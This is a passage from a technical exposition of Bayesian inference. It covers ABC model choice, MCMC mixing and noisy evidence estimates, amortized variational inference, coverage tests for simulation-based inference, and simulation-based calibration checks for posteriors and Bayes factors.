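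Two data sets each contain ten daily counts that add up to 20. In the first, every count is 2. In the second, the counts are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8. A learner compares a Poisson model with a geometric model, giving them equal prior probability. The Poisson rate has an exponential prior with mean 1, and the geometric probability has a flat prior. If the learner uses only the sum, it gets odds of 1.26 to 1 for the Poisson model with both data sets, a probability of 56%. If it uses all the counts, it gets odds of about 300 to 1 for the Poisson model with the first data set and about 190 to 1 for the geometric model with the second.

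Neither more simulations nor more data fix this. Extra simulations bring the estimate closer to 56%, and Robert and colleagues stress that the error may be unrelated to the amount of computation. If the average count stays at 2 as more days are added, the odds calculated from the sum approach about 1.2 to 1 whichever model is true, because both models can produce any average.

This error differs from the one caused by unequal gaps. If the simulated sums match the real one exactly, 56% is the correct probability given only the sum. The learner has discarded evidence, but it is not overconfident given what it kept. A reader could still mistake 56% for the probability given the full data.

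One response is to find summaries that are sufficient for the choice itself. Didelot, Everitt and colleagues (2011), in *Likelihood-free estimation of model evidence*, show how to do this for a broad class of models by combining the candidates into one larger model and using its summaries. In the example with n counts x₁ to xₙ that sum to s, the full-data odds for the Poisson model equal the odds from the sum multiplied by

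s! × C(n + s − 1, s) / ( nˢ × x₁! × … × xₙ! )

where C(n + s − 1, s) is the number of ways to divide the sum among the n days. The only part that the sum does not supply is the product of the factorials, so adding that product as a second summary recovers the exact odds. For complicated simulators, however, usually nobody knows which summaries would be sufficient.

Marin, Pillai and colleagues (2014), in *Relevant statistics for Bayesian model choice*, study a weaker requirement, that a summary lead to the right choice with enough data, even if it discards some evidence. Roughly, the summary must converge under the true model to a value that the rival cannot reproduce with any parameters. The average count alone does not meet this condition, but the average and variance together do, because at an average of 2 the variance is 2 under the Poisson model and 6 under the geometric one.

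Pudlo, Marin and colleagues (2016), in *Reliable ABC model choice via random forests*, instead train a classifier on simulated data sets labelled with the model that produced them. The classifier can use many summaries and learn which ones separate the models. It cannot detect a difference that none of the summaries contains, but its error rate on new simulated data sets can reveal that the summaries are inadequate.

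## Sampling, search and learned inference networks

A learner that doesn't use variational bounds can still be biased by how easy each hypothesis is to compute with. Markov chains, noisy estimates of the evidence and trained networks all have errors that differ between hypotheses. These errors usually favour the easier hypothesis, but a learner that keeps the best of many noisy scores tends to favour the harder one.

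### Explanations that a Markov chain does not reach

In a limited run, the share of steps a Markov chain spends in an explanation depends partly on where the chain started and how easily it moves between explanations.

Suppose explanation A has a posterior probability of 20% and explanation B has 80%, with a region of very poor fit between them. At each step, a chain in A has a 1 in 1,000 chance of crossing to B, and a chain in B has a 1 in 4,000 chance of crossing back. In the long run these rates give exactly 20% and 80%. For chains that start in A, the results are:

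| Steps | Average share of time in B | Runs that never leave A |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 34% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 74% | under 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 79% | practically none |

After 1,000 steps, the average shares give odds of about 2 to 1 for A, but the correct odds are 4 to 1 for B. The log odds are off by about 2 nats, the same error as if B's gap were 2 nats larger than A's. Single runs are often worse, since more than a third of them give A a probability of one. A variational q with one peak also drops explanations, but a chain can recover them if it runs for longer.

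Narrowness alone can make an explanation hard to find. Suppose an explanation requires each of ten parameters to lie in a particular tenth of its range. Under a flat prior, it occupies one ten-billionth of the prior volume. If it fits the data 24.4 nats better than everything else, it holds 80% of the posterior, but a program that drew proposals at random from the prior would need ten billion of them, on average, to find it. Small local moves find it sooner if the fit improves gradually as the parameters approach the right region.

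The usual precaution is to run several chains from scattered starting points and check that they agree. If they disagree, at least one has not run for long enough. But chains that all miss the same narrow explanation will agree with one another. A high rejection rate is no reassurance either. *Where do hypotheses come from?* (Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman, 2017) points out that it means only that the current hypothesis is better than the ones proposed, and there may be better ones that the chain never proposes.

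### Noisy estimates of the evidence

As with the eight-schools model, noisy importance-sampling estimates of the evidence can act much like a lower bound, because their logarithms are too low on average. Suppose an estimate is equally likely to be half the true evidence or one and a half times it. The two values average to the true evidence, but their logarithms are off by −0.69 and +0.41 nats, an average error of −0.14 nats.

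The error has an exact formula if the log estimate follows a bell curve. Let its error have mean m and standard deviation s. The estimate is then the true evidence times exp(error), and the average of exp(error) is exp(m + s²/2). For an unbiased estimate this average must equal 1, so

m = −s²/2

With s = 2, the log estimate is 2 nats too low on average, and 84% of runs underestimate the evidence. The 1.6% of runs that give more than ten times the true evidence contribute 44% of the average evidence estimate.

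Suppose hypotheses A and B have equal evidence, with s = 2 for A and s = 0.5 for B. In a single comparison, B gets the higher score 82% of the time. If the learner instead scores each hypothesis many times and keeps the best score, the bias reverses and favors A, because the best of many scores lies further above their average when the scores are noisier. The next table gives the average error of the best score, in nats.

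| Runs per hypothesis | Error for A | Error for B | A's average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.00 | −0.13 | −1.88 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 3.02 | 1.13 | 1.89 |
| 1,000 | 4.48 | 1.50 | 2.99 |

The two effects cancel almost exactly with six runs. With a hundred runs, the learner favours A about as strongly as it favoured B with one run.

The same thing happens when a learner searches through many hypotheses. Suppose it knows the evidence of one hypothesis exactly, and a hundred rivals each have 2 nats less evidence but noisy scores with s = 2. On average, the highest score among the rivals is 1 nat above that of the better hypothesis. Scoring the winner again with fresh draws removes this selection effect. Averaging all the estimates for each hypothesis before taking the logarithm avoids the effect and also reduces the original downward bias. Restarting a variational optimiser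 and keeping the highest bound is safer if the program can calculate each bound exactly, because no lower bound exceeds the log evidence.

### Two errors in a shared inference network

Suppose the network in amortized inference always outputs a Gaussian without correlations. For each data set, one such Gaussian, q*, is closest to the exact posterior p, but the network may output a different one, q. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) splits the gap accordingly:

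KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q* ‖ p) + [ KL(q ‖ p) − KL(q* ‖ p) ]

The first term on the right comes from the limits of the output family, and no amount of training can remove it. The term in brackets is the error of the shared network. (The tutorial reserves the name "approximation gap" for the first term alone.)

*Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) measured both parts of the gap in networks trained on images. Each part accounted for nearly half of the gap on handwritten digits. The shared network's error was the larger part on pictures of clothing, and by a wider margin on colour photographs. Using a bigger inference network mainly reduced this error. But *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that an inference network with too much capacity can overfit the training data and do worse on new data.

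The error is likely to be worst for data sets that are rare in training. Training minimises the average gap, so a type of data set that makes up 1% of the training data gets 1% of the weight. Suppose a network is too limited to tell this rare type from a common type that makes up the other 99%, so it gives both the same posterior mean. If the two exact posteriors are equally wide and their means are 3 standard deviations apart, the average gap is smallest when the shared mean is 0.03 standard deviations from the right mean for the common type and 2.97 from the right mean for the rare type. The gap is half the squared distance, which is 0.0005 nats for common data sets and 4.4 nats for rare ones. The average gap is only 0.045 nats, so the problem would be hard to notice from the training score.

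Even a network with enough capacity has to learn the rare cases from few examples. In *On the challenges of learning with inference networks on sparse, high-dimensional data*, Krishnan, Liang and Hoffman (2017) measured the effect using a network that took the word counts of a Wikipedia article as input and output a Gaussian over 100 hidden quantities. For each of 20,000 articles, they compared this Gaussian with one optimised for that article alone. The divergence between the two tended to rise with the number of rare words in the article, with a rank correlation of about 0.88 on the training data. Longer articles probably contain more rare words, so length may explain some of this. Making the inference network deeper did not solve the problem.

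Optimising q for each article, starting from the network's output, did help. Krishnan and colleagues measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, on a collection of news stories. A deep model's perplexity fell from 384 with the network's output alone to 344 when they refined q only at test time, and to 331 when they also refined it during training. Refinement during training helps because the model learns from whatever q it receives. On Wikipedia, a deep model trained without refinement used only about ten of its hidden quantities, much like the pruning seen in mean-field learners. Refinement increased training time on a set of film ratings from 8 hours to a day and a half.

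Rarity can also distort comparisons between hypotheses. Suppose a learner trains a separate network for each hypothesis, using data simulated from that hypothesis, and then compares lower bounds on the log evidence. Each network is trained least on data that are improbable under its hypothesis. When such data are observed, the hypothesis should lose weight for predicting them poorly, but it probably loses too much because the gap between its bound and the true log evidence is large. The learner would then reject it too confidently.

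### Why a tighter bound can train a worse network

A learner can tighten the lower bound without changing the form of q, by averaging several importance-sampling draws before taking the logarithm. With K draws z₁ to z_K of the hidden quantities from q, the bound is

E[ log( (1/K) Σ p(D, z_k) / q(z_k) ) ]

With K = 1 sample, the importance-weighted bound is the usual ELBO, and it rises toward the log evidence as K grows. Rainforth, Kosiorek and colleagues show in *Tighter Variational Bounds are Not Necessarily Better* (2018) that increasing K can make the inference network worse.

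The network learns by following the slope of the bound with respect to its weights. With enough draws, the estimate of the evidence is accurate for almost any q, so the bound barely depends on the network and the slope approaches zero. Rainforth and colleagues prove that the slope shrinks in proportion to 1/K, where K is the number of draws, while the random noise in its estimate shrinks only in proportion to 1/√K. The ratio of signal to noise falls as 1/√K, so going from 1 draw to 64 cuts it to an eighth, and with enough draws the network's updates are close to random. The model's own parameters don't have this problem, because their slope approaches that of the log evidence, which is generally not zero.

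Increasing K also has a benefit, because the average slope then points toward a q that estimates the evidence with less variance. But in a test problem with 20 hidden quantities, the noise outweighed this benefit.

Rainforth and colleagues then trained models of handwritten digits with 64 draws per image. The first method trained both the model and the inference network on a single tight bound that used all 64 draws. The second trained the model on the same bound but trained the inference network on the average of four looser bounds with 16 draws each. On new images, the second method scored better on the tight bound (−85.68 nats, against −86.11 for the first), even though only the first had trained its inference network on that bound.

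The ordinary ELBO produced the smallest estimated divergence between the inference network and its target, 0.47 nats against 1.59 for the tight bound. But it also gave lower log evidence on new images, about −86.2 nats against −84.5. Rainforth and colleagues suggest that the ELBO may have led to a simpler model, whose posterior is easier for a network to learn. If so, the parameter estimates would again have moved to where the approximation is good. A small divergence is therefore weak evidence of a good inference network when the model can also change.

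### Coverage tests on scientific simulators

Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, tested whether methods for scientific simulators produce overconfident posteriors. They compared seven algorithms:

- **Amortized methods.** Neural posterior estimation trains a network to output the posterior. Neural ratio estimation trains a classifier to tell matched pairs of parameters and data from mismatched ones, and converts its output into a posterior.
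- **Sequential neural methods.** Three algorithms work on one observed data set at a time. They learn the posterior, the likelihood or the classifier's ratio over several rounds, and each round simulates from the parameters that looked plausible in the last.
- **Approximate Bayesian computation.** One version keeps the simulations closest to the observed data, and the other improves its proposals step by step.

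The seven benchmarks included models of an epidemic on a grid, a queue of customers, predators and prey, particle collisions, and gravitational waves from two merging black holes. Hermans and colleagues inferred at most three parameters in each.

They measured expected coverage. They drew parameters from the prior, simulated data, computed the approximate posterior and found the smallest region that held, say, 95% of its probability. They repeated this and counted how often the region contained the true parameters. It should do so 95% of the time for a calibrated method, and does so less often for an overconfident one. They used at least 5,000 simulated data sets for each amortized method. They used only 300 for each of the other methods, which need a new fit for every data set. With 300, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points at the 95% level.

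Every algorithm that Hermans and colleagues tested was overconfident in at least one setting. They present the results as curves and do not give an overall rate. Overconfidence was worst in the non-amortized methods when simulations were few, although these methods are designed to need fewer simulations. Training sets ranged from about 1,000 to 131,000 simulations, and even the largest did not guarantee adequate coverage.

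Hermans and colleagues suggest that sequential methods can reinforce their own mistakes. If an early round wrongly gives some parameters a low probability, the next round runs few simulations there, which makes the error hard to detect. Approximate Bayesian computation sometimes gave overconfident results even though it compared complete data sets instead of summaries. It had to accept simulations that only roughly matched the data, which can shift probability to the wrong parameters.

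Testing an amortized method took about 200 days of processor time, and testing a non-amortized one took about 2,800. The two astronomy simulators were too slow to use for testing the non-amortized methods. The study provides little evidence about MCMC. Hermans and colleagues knew of no similar coverage study for it, but they expected similar results.

Good coverage is not enough to make a posterior useful. A method that ignores the data and always returns the prior has perfect coverage. Coverage is also an average over data sets, so a method can have good coverage while being overconfident on some data sets and underconfident on others.

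### Ensembles and deliberately cautious estimators

Averaging the posteriors of five networks, each trained separately on the same simulations, consistently gave higher coverage than the average single network. Larger ensembles raised coverage further, but some remained overconfident. Training each network on its own random resample of the simulations did not always help, perhaps because each network then had fewer distinct examples.

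The variance of an averaged posterior is the average variance of its members plus the variance of their centres. If the correct standard deviation is 1 and each network's posterior has a standard deviation of 0.8, the ensemble's is 1 when the standard deviation of the centres is 0.6. Averaging also limits the damage from one bad network, because an ensemble of five gives the true parameters at least a fifth of the density that its best member gives them. Averaging does not correct a mistake that all five networks make, such as missing the same explanation.

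Amortized methods also let the user correct a network's stated coverage. If its 99% regions contain the truth 95% of the time, the user can report them as 95% regions.

Delaunoy's thesis, *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2024, online 2026), develops methods designed to be cautious. Delaunoy argues that an overconfident posterior can lead scientists to reject a true theory, whereas an underconfident one only fails to reject a false theory.

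One of these methods, called balancing, adds a penalty during training. For neural ratio estimation, the penalty pushes the classifier's average output on matched pairs plus its average output on mismatched pairs toward 1. The exact classifier satisfies this condition, so the penalty does not rule out the right answer. Its effect on an imperfect classifier follows from a short argument. Let c(θ, D) be the classifier's output, and define

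r(θ, D) = c(θ, D) × [ p(θ, D) + p(θ) p(D) ]

The balance condition makes r add up to one, so r is a probability distribution. The exact classifier's output divided by c equals p(θ, D) / r(θ, D), and the average of this ratio over matched pairs is at least 1 for any distribution r. In this averaged sense, the classifier tends to be less sure than it should be that matched pairs match, and likewise that mismatched pairs do not. It can still be overconfident on some data sets, but Delaunoy reports that balanced algorithms are often close to calibrated or underconfident.

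The other method uses Bayesian neural networks, which average over many plausible settings of a network's weights. It needs no penalty and works with few simulations, so it suits simulators that are slow to run. Delaunoy developed a new prior over the weights for this method and found less overconfidence than in similar methods without it. However, the posterior over the weights is also intractable, so it must be approximated too, which may add error.

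Error bars typically shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so a method whose error bars are 1.5 times too wide needs about 2.25 times as much data to rule out the same values.

Excess width can also change the odds between hypotheses if the learner uses q to compute a lower bound. For a Gaussian posterior with independent parameters, a q that is 1.5 times too wide in every direction has a gap of 0.22 nats per parameter. With ten parameters, the gap is 2.2 nats, which divides the hypothesis's weight by about 9. If the excess width is larger for some hypotheses than for others, a q that overstates uncertainty about the parameters can therefore make the learner overconfident about which hypothesis is true.

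### Human hypothesis generation

People also have to find hypotheses before they can weigh them. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of Johannes Kepler, who tried circles and several other shapes for the planets' orbits before arriving at ellipses. They propose that people search with something like a short Markov chain, which starts from any examples the question mentions. The judged probability of a category is the share of steps the chain spends in it.

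They tested this with a guessing game. Participants learned that a scene contained one object, such as a table, and estimated the probability that it also contained something beginning with a given letter, such as C. Some questions listed typical examples, asking about a chair, a computer, a curtain or any other object starting with C. Others listed unlikely examples, such as a cannon, a cow or a canoe, and others listed none. All three versions describe the same category, so a consistent reasoner would give the same answer to each.

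With a short chain, the estimated probability that the object's name begins with C depends on where the chain starts. If it starts at a chair, and a chair is ten times more probable than most alternatives, the chain accepts about one proposal in ten and stays for about ten steps, which raises the estimate. If it starts at a cannon, which is improbable, it accepts almost any proposal and soon leaves, often for an object that doesn't begin with C, which lowers the estimate.

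| Experiment | Participants | Change from the first experiment | Typical examples raised estimates | Unlikely examples lowered estimates | Samples in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | – | yes | yes | 230 |
| 2 | 180 | same examples paired with different visible objects | no | yes | 230 |
| 3 | 62 | 5 seconds to answer instead of 20 | yes | yes | 170 |
| 4 | 69 | three digits to remember | yes | yes | 110 |

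The second experiment showed that the effect depends on the evidence. A coffee maker is an unlikely example next to a road but a typical one next to a sink, and participants' estimates changed accordingly.

The model predicts that both effects grow when people have less time or attention, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the third experiment, faster answers showed a stronger effect of typical examples but no significant difference in the effect of unlikely ones. In the fourth, the memory task strengthened only the effect of unlikely examples. The fitted number of samples fell, but nobody observed those samples directly. The model's other free parameter, the number of hidden objects a person considers, also fell, from six to three to two.

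Another sampling model, which draws its hypotheses independently, can explain why typical examples raise estimates but not why unlikely ones lower them. The lowering effect therefore favours a chain in which each hypothesis affects the next. But random local steps may describe too crudely how people find new ideas. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) notes that people learning a video game form a theory of how it works quickly, through a process that looks more guided than arbitrary.

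*Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* (2026) describes a model with some of this guidance, for a puzzle in which people work out which keys open which boxes. The model starts with a list of simple rules, such as matching by colour, and adds a generator of new hypotheses. The generator keeps every pairing that has already worked and makes failed pairings less likely, by an amount that depends on how reliable the evidence seems. A parameter divides the prior probability between the generator and the listed rules, so how easily a learner can think of a hypothesis directly affects its prior probability.

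## Simulation-based calibration

When the exact posterior can't be computed, an approximation can't be compared with it directly, but simulated data allow an indirect check. If a program draws a parameter from the prior and then uses it to generate data, that parameter is a draw from the exact posterior for those data. The method under test produces its own draws for the same data. If the method is accurate, the known parameter should be statistically indistinguishable from those draws. Simulation-based calibration (SBC) checks this over many simulated data sets by recording where the known parameter ranks among the draws.

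### Why the rank is uniform

Let θ* be a parameter drawn from the prior, and let D be data simulated from it. The density of this pair is p(θ*) p(D | θ*), which by Bayes' rule equals p(D) p(θ* | D). Now suppose that the method returns M independent draws from the exact posterior, θ₁ to θ_M. The density of the whole collection is

p(D) × p(θ* | D) × p(θ₁ | D) × … × p(θ_M | D)

Swapping θ* with any of the draws leaves this product unchanged, so the M + 1 values are exchangeable given the data. When they are sorted, θ* is equally likely to land in each of the M + 1 places. Its rank, the number of draws below it, is therefore uniform over 0, 1, …, M, as long as there are no ties.

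Suppose that for the coin of unknown bias, θ* is 0.55 and ten flips give seven heads. About 19% of the exact posterior lies below 0.55, so with 99 draws the rank will be about 19. Over many repetitions, each with a new θ* and ten new flips, every rank from 0 to 99 should come up equally often.

The proof also covers any number calculated from the parameters, alone or together with the data, such as the sum of two parameters or a forecast. However, a method can produce uniform ranks without being exact, because its errors on different data sets can cancel.

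### Running the test

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, gave the procedure its usual form:

1. Draw θ* from the prior.
2. Simulate a data set from θ*.
3. Run the method on the data and take M draws from its approximate posterior.
4. Count how many of the draws are below θ*.
5. Repeat with a new θ* and new data, and plot all the ranks as a histogram.

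The repetition matters because a single simulation can be misleading. In a variation on an example from Talts and colleagues, an unknown quantity has a bell-curve prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and an instrument measures it with noise of variance 1. The true value is 0 and the reading is 2.1. The exact posterior has a mean of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the true value is 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. A faulty program that sets the prior and noise variances to 10 gets the same mean but a standard deviation of 2.24. The true value is then only half a standard deviation from the mean, so on this data set the faulty program looks better than the correct one.

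MCMC draws need to be thinned because successive draws resemble one another and tend to fall on the same side of θ*. Without thinning, the histogram has spikes at its ends even when the chain is sampling correctly. If 5,000 draws contain about as much information as 500 independent ones, the program keeps every tenth draw. If that leaves too few, it runs the chain for longer. According to Talts and colleagues, spikes that remain after thinning are strong evidence that the chain is not exploring the posterior properly.

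Ties occur when the unknown is discrete, such as which of two hypotheses is true. In *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023) break ties at random. If 30 draws are below θ* and 20 equal it, they pick the rank uniformly from 30 to 50. They prove that this makes the ranks of an exact method uniform again.

More simulations let the test detect smaller errors. Talts and colleagues found that about 20 simulations per histogram bar work well. With 99 draws there are 100 possible ranks, and grouping them into 20 bars of five ranks each would require 400 simulations. Even for an exact method the bars will be uneven, with 99% of them containing between roughly 10 and 32 simulations. Most of the computation goes into running the full method once per simulation, but the runs are independent and can be split across computers.

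### Reading the ranks

The shape of the histogram reveals the kind of error. Suppose the exact posterior is always a bell curve, and q is a bell curve with the wrong width or the wrong centre. With many draws per data set, the ranks are distributed as follows:

| Approximate posterior q | Lowest tenth of ranks | Middle fifth | Highest tenth | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 10% | 20% | 10% | 95% |
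| Half the correct standard deviation | 26% | 10% | 26% | 67% |
| Twice the correct standard deviation | 0.5% | 39% | 0.5% | over 99.9% |
| Centre too high by half a standard deviation | 22% | 18% | 4% | 92% |

When q is too narrow, θ* often lies outside most of the draws, so the ranks pile up at both ends and the histogram is U-shaped. For a normal distribution, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations to each side of the mean. If q has half the correct standard deviation, its interval extends only 0.98 correct standard deviations to each side and contains θ* about 67% of the time. When q is too wide, θ* usually lies near the middle of the draws and the histogram has a central hump. When q is centered too high, few draws fall below θ*, so low ranks are too common.

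If q's standard deviation is half what it should be, 100 simulations are enough to detect the error, because only about 67 of the 95% intervals would contain the truth instead of about 95. If the standard deviation is only 10% too small, coverage is 92%. The standard error with 100 simulations is about 2 percentage points, so that shortfall could easily be chance.

Talts and colleagues ran the test on several common methods, including a variational program applied to a straight-line regression with known noise. The program greatly underestimated the slope, whereas MCMC passed the test. The exact posterior is Gaussian, so even a mean-field q should have the correct mean after a successful fit. The error therefore probably came from the optimiser rather than the independence assumption.

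They also tested MCMC on the eight-schools model, with 10,000 simulated data sets for each of its two forms. In the centred form, the ranks of τ, the spread between schools, were clearly not uniform, because the chain has trouble entering the narrow part of the funnel where τ is small. In the non-centred form, the thinned chain passed the uniformity check. The choice of form can therefore distort sampling as well as lower bounds.

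Their last example was a map of HIV prevalence in Kenya, fitted with a method built on Laplace approximations. A histogram of 1,000 ranks looked flat, but a plot of the cumulative share of ranks, which is more sensitive to small errors, showed slightly too many low ranks. Talts and colleagues considered the method good enough for Kenya, where prevalence was about 5.4%, but not for a country such as Australia, where it was 0.1% and a similar survey would return mostly zeros. The result of an SBC test therefore depends on the prior that generates the data.

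The test can fail whenever the simulator, the model code and the algorithm don't all agree, and a failure doesn't identify which of them is wrong. For example, when Talts and colleagues simulated regression data with a prior ten times wider than the one in the fitting program, the histogram was U-shaped, as it would be for an overconfident method.

### From averages to ranks

The idea behind these tests is older than SBC. If a learner averages the exact posterior over data sets simulated from the prior, the average is the prior itself:

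∫ p(θ | D) p(D) dD = p(θ)

Evidence for a value of θ in some data sets is balanced by evidence against it in others. Geweke used this fact in 2004 to check MCMC programs. His procedure alternates between drawing parameters given the data and drawing new data given the parameters. If the program is correct, the parameters it draws follow the prior. Talts and colleagues argue that each new data set closely reflects the current parameters, so the procedure moves slowly and it is hard to know when to trust the comparison with the prior.

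In 2006 Cook, Gelman and Rubin fitted a model to each simulated data set separately and computed the share of the posterior below the true parameter. Across data sets, this share should be uniform between 0 and 1. But with 100 draws the computed share has only 101 possible values, including exactly 0 and exactly 1, which their test converts into infinite scores. When Talts and colleagues applied the procedure to a regression that MCMC fits very accurately, the test falsely indicated serious errors. Ranks avoid this problem because their exact distribution is known for any number of draws.

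Modrák and colleagues show that comparing the average posterior with the prior is different from SBC, though people often treat it as if it were SBC. For a given test quantity, some wrong posteriors pass this comparison and fail SBC, and others do the reverse.

### Test quantities that depend on the data

Before Modrák and colleagues' study, users of SBC ranked almost only the parameters, and many researchers believed that the test could never detect a method that ignores the data and returns the prior. With such a method, θ* and all the draws come independently from the same prior, so the rank of any parameter is uniform. Bürkner, Schmitt and Radev (2025) respond to this problem in *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* by also measuring sharpness, or how small the uncertainty regions are, and preferring the sharpest calibrated method.

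Modrák and colleagues solve this by ranking a quantity that depends on the data, such as the likelihood p(D | θ). The parameter θ* that generated the data tends to fit them better than a random draw from the prior. In the example with noise variance 1, θ* has a higher likelihood than a prior draw 70% of the time with one measurement and 87% of the time with ten. For draws from the exact posterior, the figure would be 50%, so the likelihood ranks soon show that the method is wrong.

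Modrák and colleagues prove that the ratio of the exact posterior density to q's density can reveal any error in q. The ratio's average over draws from q is 1, and its average over the exact posterior is larger than 1 unless the two distributions agree. θ* therefore tends to rank too high on every data set where q is wrong, so the errors cannot cancel. Computing this ratio requires the exact posterior, but the likelihood is a practical substitute because it is one of the two factors that make up the exact posterior.

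Modrák and colleagues tried this on a model with two unknown means and correlated measurements, where they knew the exact posterior and could introduce errors on purpose. Most of the studies used three observations.

| Error in the posterior | Ranks of the two parameters | Ranks of the likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the prior | no sign of error | error clear after a handful of simulations |
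| Ignores one of 3 observations | no sign of error | error clear after about 20 |
| Ignores one of 20 observations | no sign of error | only a small discrepancy after 1,000 |
| Correct widths but no correlation | no sign of error | error clear quickly |
| Small random shift in each fit | error appears slowly | error appears sooner |
| Opposite errors for positive and negative data | no sign of error | error appears eventually |

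The likelihood of the single missing observation revealed the third error much sooner than the likelihood of all 20 observations did. A user who suspects that a program mishandles part of the data can therefore test that part separately.

The fourth error arises when a mean-field q minimises KL(p ‖ q). The two unknowns in this model had a correlation of 0.8, which q omits. As a result, its 95% intervals for their sum contain the truth only 86% of the time, and its intervals for their difference are more than twice as wide as they should be. Ranking only the individual parameters would not reveal this error.

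Modrák and colleagues constructed the last error deliberately. It makes low ranks too common when the average observation is positive and too rare when it is negative, so the two deviations cancel. Ranking the absolute value of a parameter exposed the error immediately. They could not find a plausible mistake that would produce such a pattern, so they doubt it matters much in practice.

Other quantities sometimes reveal an error faster than the likelihood does. In one case from Modrák and colleagues, users of an online forum wanted a program for a list of proportions in increasing order, and one of the three proposed solutions had an exponent that was off by one. The ranks of the smallest proportion and of the prior density revealed the error quickly, while those of the likelihood did so slowly. The resulting bias was small enough that an informal check would probably have missed it. Modrák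 and colleagues recommend ranking every parameter, the likelihood, and a few quantities that matter for the purpose at hand. Testing many more would raise the chance of a false alarm.

### Testing the probability of a hypothesis

SBC can also test the probabilities a learner gives to whole hypotheses. The program draws a hypothesis from the prior, then parameters for it, then data. The learner sees only the data and reports a probability for each hypothesis. Modrák, Stroppel and Bürkner (2025), in *Simulation-based validation of Bayes factor computation*, prove that with two hypotheses and unlimited simulations, ranking the true hypothesis is equivalent to checking ordinary calibration, which requires, for example, that hypothesis A be true in 70% of the data sets for which the learner gives it a probability of 70%. With a limited number of simulations, checking calibration directly is usually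 more sensitive than ranking.

Suppose hypotheses A and B have equal priors and an experiment has two possible results. One result favours A by 2 nats, which makes A's exact probability 0.88, and the other favours B by the same amount, which makes A's exact probability 0.12. Each result occurs in half of the simulations. The table gives the probability that each learner reports for A.

| Learner | Result favours A | Result favours B | Average |
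|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Log odds shifted 3 nats against A | 0.27 | 0.007 | 0.14 |
| Log odds shifted 3 nats toward the leader | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.50 |
| Hypotheses swapped by mistake | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Returns the prior | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The second row shows the effect of unequal approximation error when A's gap is 3 nats larger than B's. The average belief in A falls from 0.50 to 0.14, although A generated half of the data sets. After ten simulations the average has a standard error of about 0.04, so the bias would be obvious. The learner can detect it without knowing either gap or the exact evidence of either hypothesis.

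The average is still right in the third and fourth rows, so only a calibration check reveals the error. When the third learner reports 99.3%, A is true 88% of the time. The last learner is calibrated, since half of the hypotheses to which it gives 50% are true. Detecting its error requires a test quantity that depends on the data, such as the likelihood.

Modrák, Stroppel and Bürkner compared the checks on 25 counts drawn from either a Poisson distribution or a more spread-out one with the same average. They introduced errors into the Bayes factor, the ratio of the two models' evidences. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 2 nats to its logarithm left the average belief almost unchanged, but the calibration checks detected the noise fairly quickly. When the Bayes factor ignored half of the counts, it passed both the average and the calibration check, and only data-dependent quantities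 revealed the error.

When they added 2 nats to every log Bayes factor, all the checks detected the error quickly, and comparing the average belief with the prior took the fewest simulations. The added error is close to the 2.1-nat handicap that a mean-field q gave the centred eight-schools model. So comparing averages, the crudest check, is the most efficient when the gap difference is roughly constant across data sets. They recommend several hundred simulations for validating a new method.

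Another check uses the fact that the Bayes factor in favour of a false hypothesis averages exactly 1. If B is true, the average of p(D | A) / p(D | B) over the data is the sum of p(D | A) over all data sets, which is 1. Modrák, Stroppel and Bürkner point out that this average can depend on rare, very large values. If the hypotheses are two bell curves with standard deviation 1 and centres 2 apart, bringing the standard error below 0.1 takes more than 5,000 simulations.

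*Optimality of the Half-Order Exponent in the Turing-Good Identities for Bayes Factors* (2026) avoids this by using square roots. If R is the Bayes factor in favour of A, the average of √R when B is true should equal the average of 1/√R when A is true. For the same two bell curves, 64 simulations under each hypothesis are enough for a standard error below 0.1. A constant shift in the log Bayes factor multiplies the first average and divides the second by the same factor, so the logarithm of the first divided by the second equals the shift. In the example with A and B, both averages should be 0.65, but the 3-nat shift changes them to 0.14 and 2.90, and the logarithm of their ratio is −3.

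*B-B plot* (2026) compares how often each value of the approximate Bayes factor occurs under the two hypotheses. A value of 10 should occur ten times as often when the favoured hypothesis is true as when the other is true. According to the paper, a Bayes factor can meet this condition and still be far from the correct one. One example is the odds based only on the sum of the counts in the earlier choice between a Poisson and a geometric model.

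### Tests of Bayes factors in psychology

Psychologists often use Bayes factors to decide whether an experimental condition has any effect. A common way to compute them is bridge sampling, which estimates the evidence for each hypothesis from MCMC draws. *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* (Schad, Nicenboim and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to test such estimates with simulations of this kind, though it compared the average posterior with the prior instead of using ranks.

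They simulated 500 experiments in which 15 people responded under two conditions, with a 50% prior probability that the condition had an effect. With bridge sampling, the average posterior probability of an effect was 49.9%, with a 95% interval from 45.5% to 54.3%. The average was 72% when there was an effect and 27% when there was none. Based on these figures, a constant shift of 1 nat would have moved the overall average by an estimated 14 percentage points, so the test could have detected a shift of a little over 0.3 nats, but not a much smaller one.

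Schad and colleagues then fitted a model that assumed the condition affected everyone equally, although its effect varied from person to person in the simulations. The average probability of an effect rose to 58.6%. This error came from a wrong model, not from approximation, and the test detected it only because the simulator included the variation that the fitted model left out.

They also tried the Savage–Dickey method, which divides the posterior density at zero effect by the prior density there to get the Bayes factor for no effect. The average probability was again close to 50%. But when they analysed one data set with a large effect 100 times, changing only the random draws, the Bayes factors varied widely, because very few draws land near zero when the posterior is far from it. With equal priors, noise that raises some probabilities and lowers others leaves the average near 50%, so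 checking the average cannot detect it.

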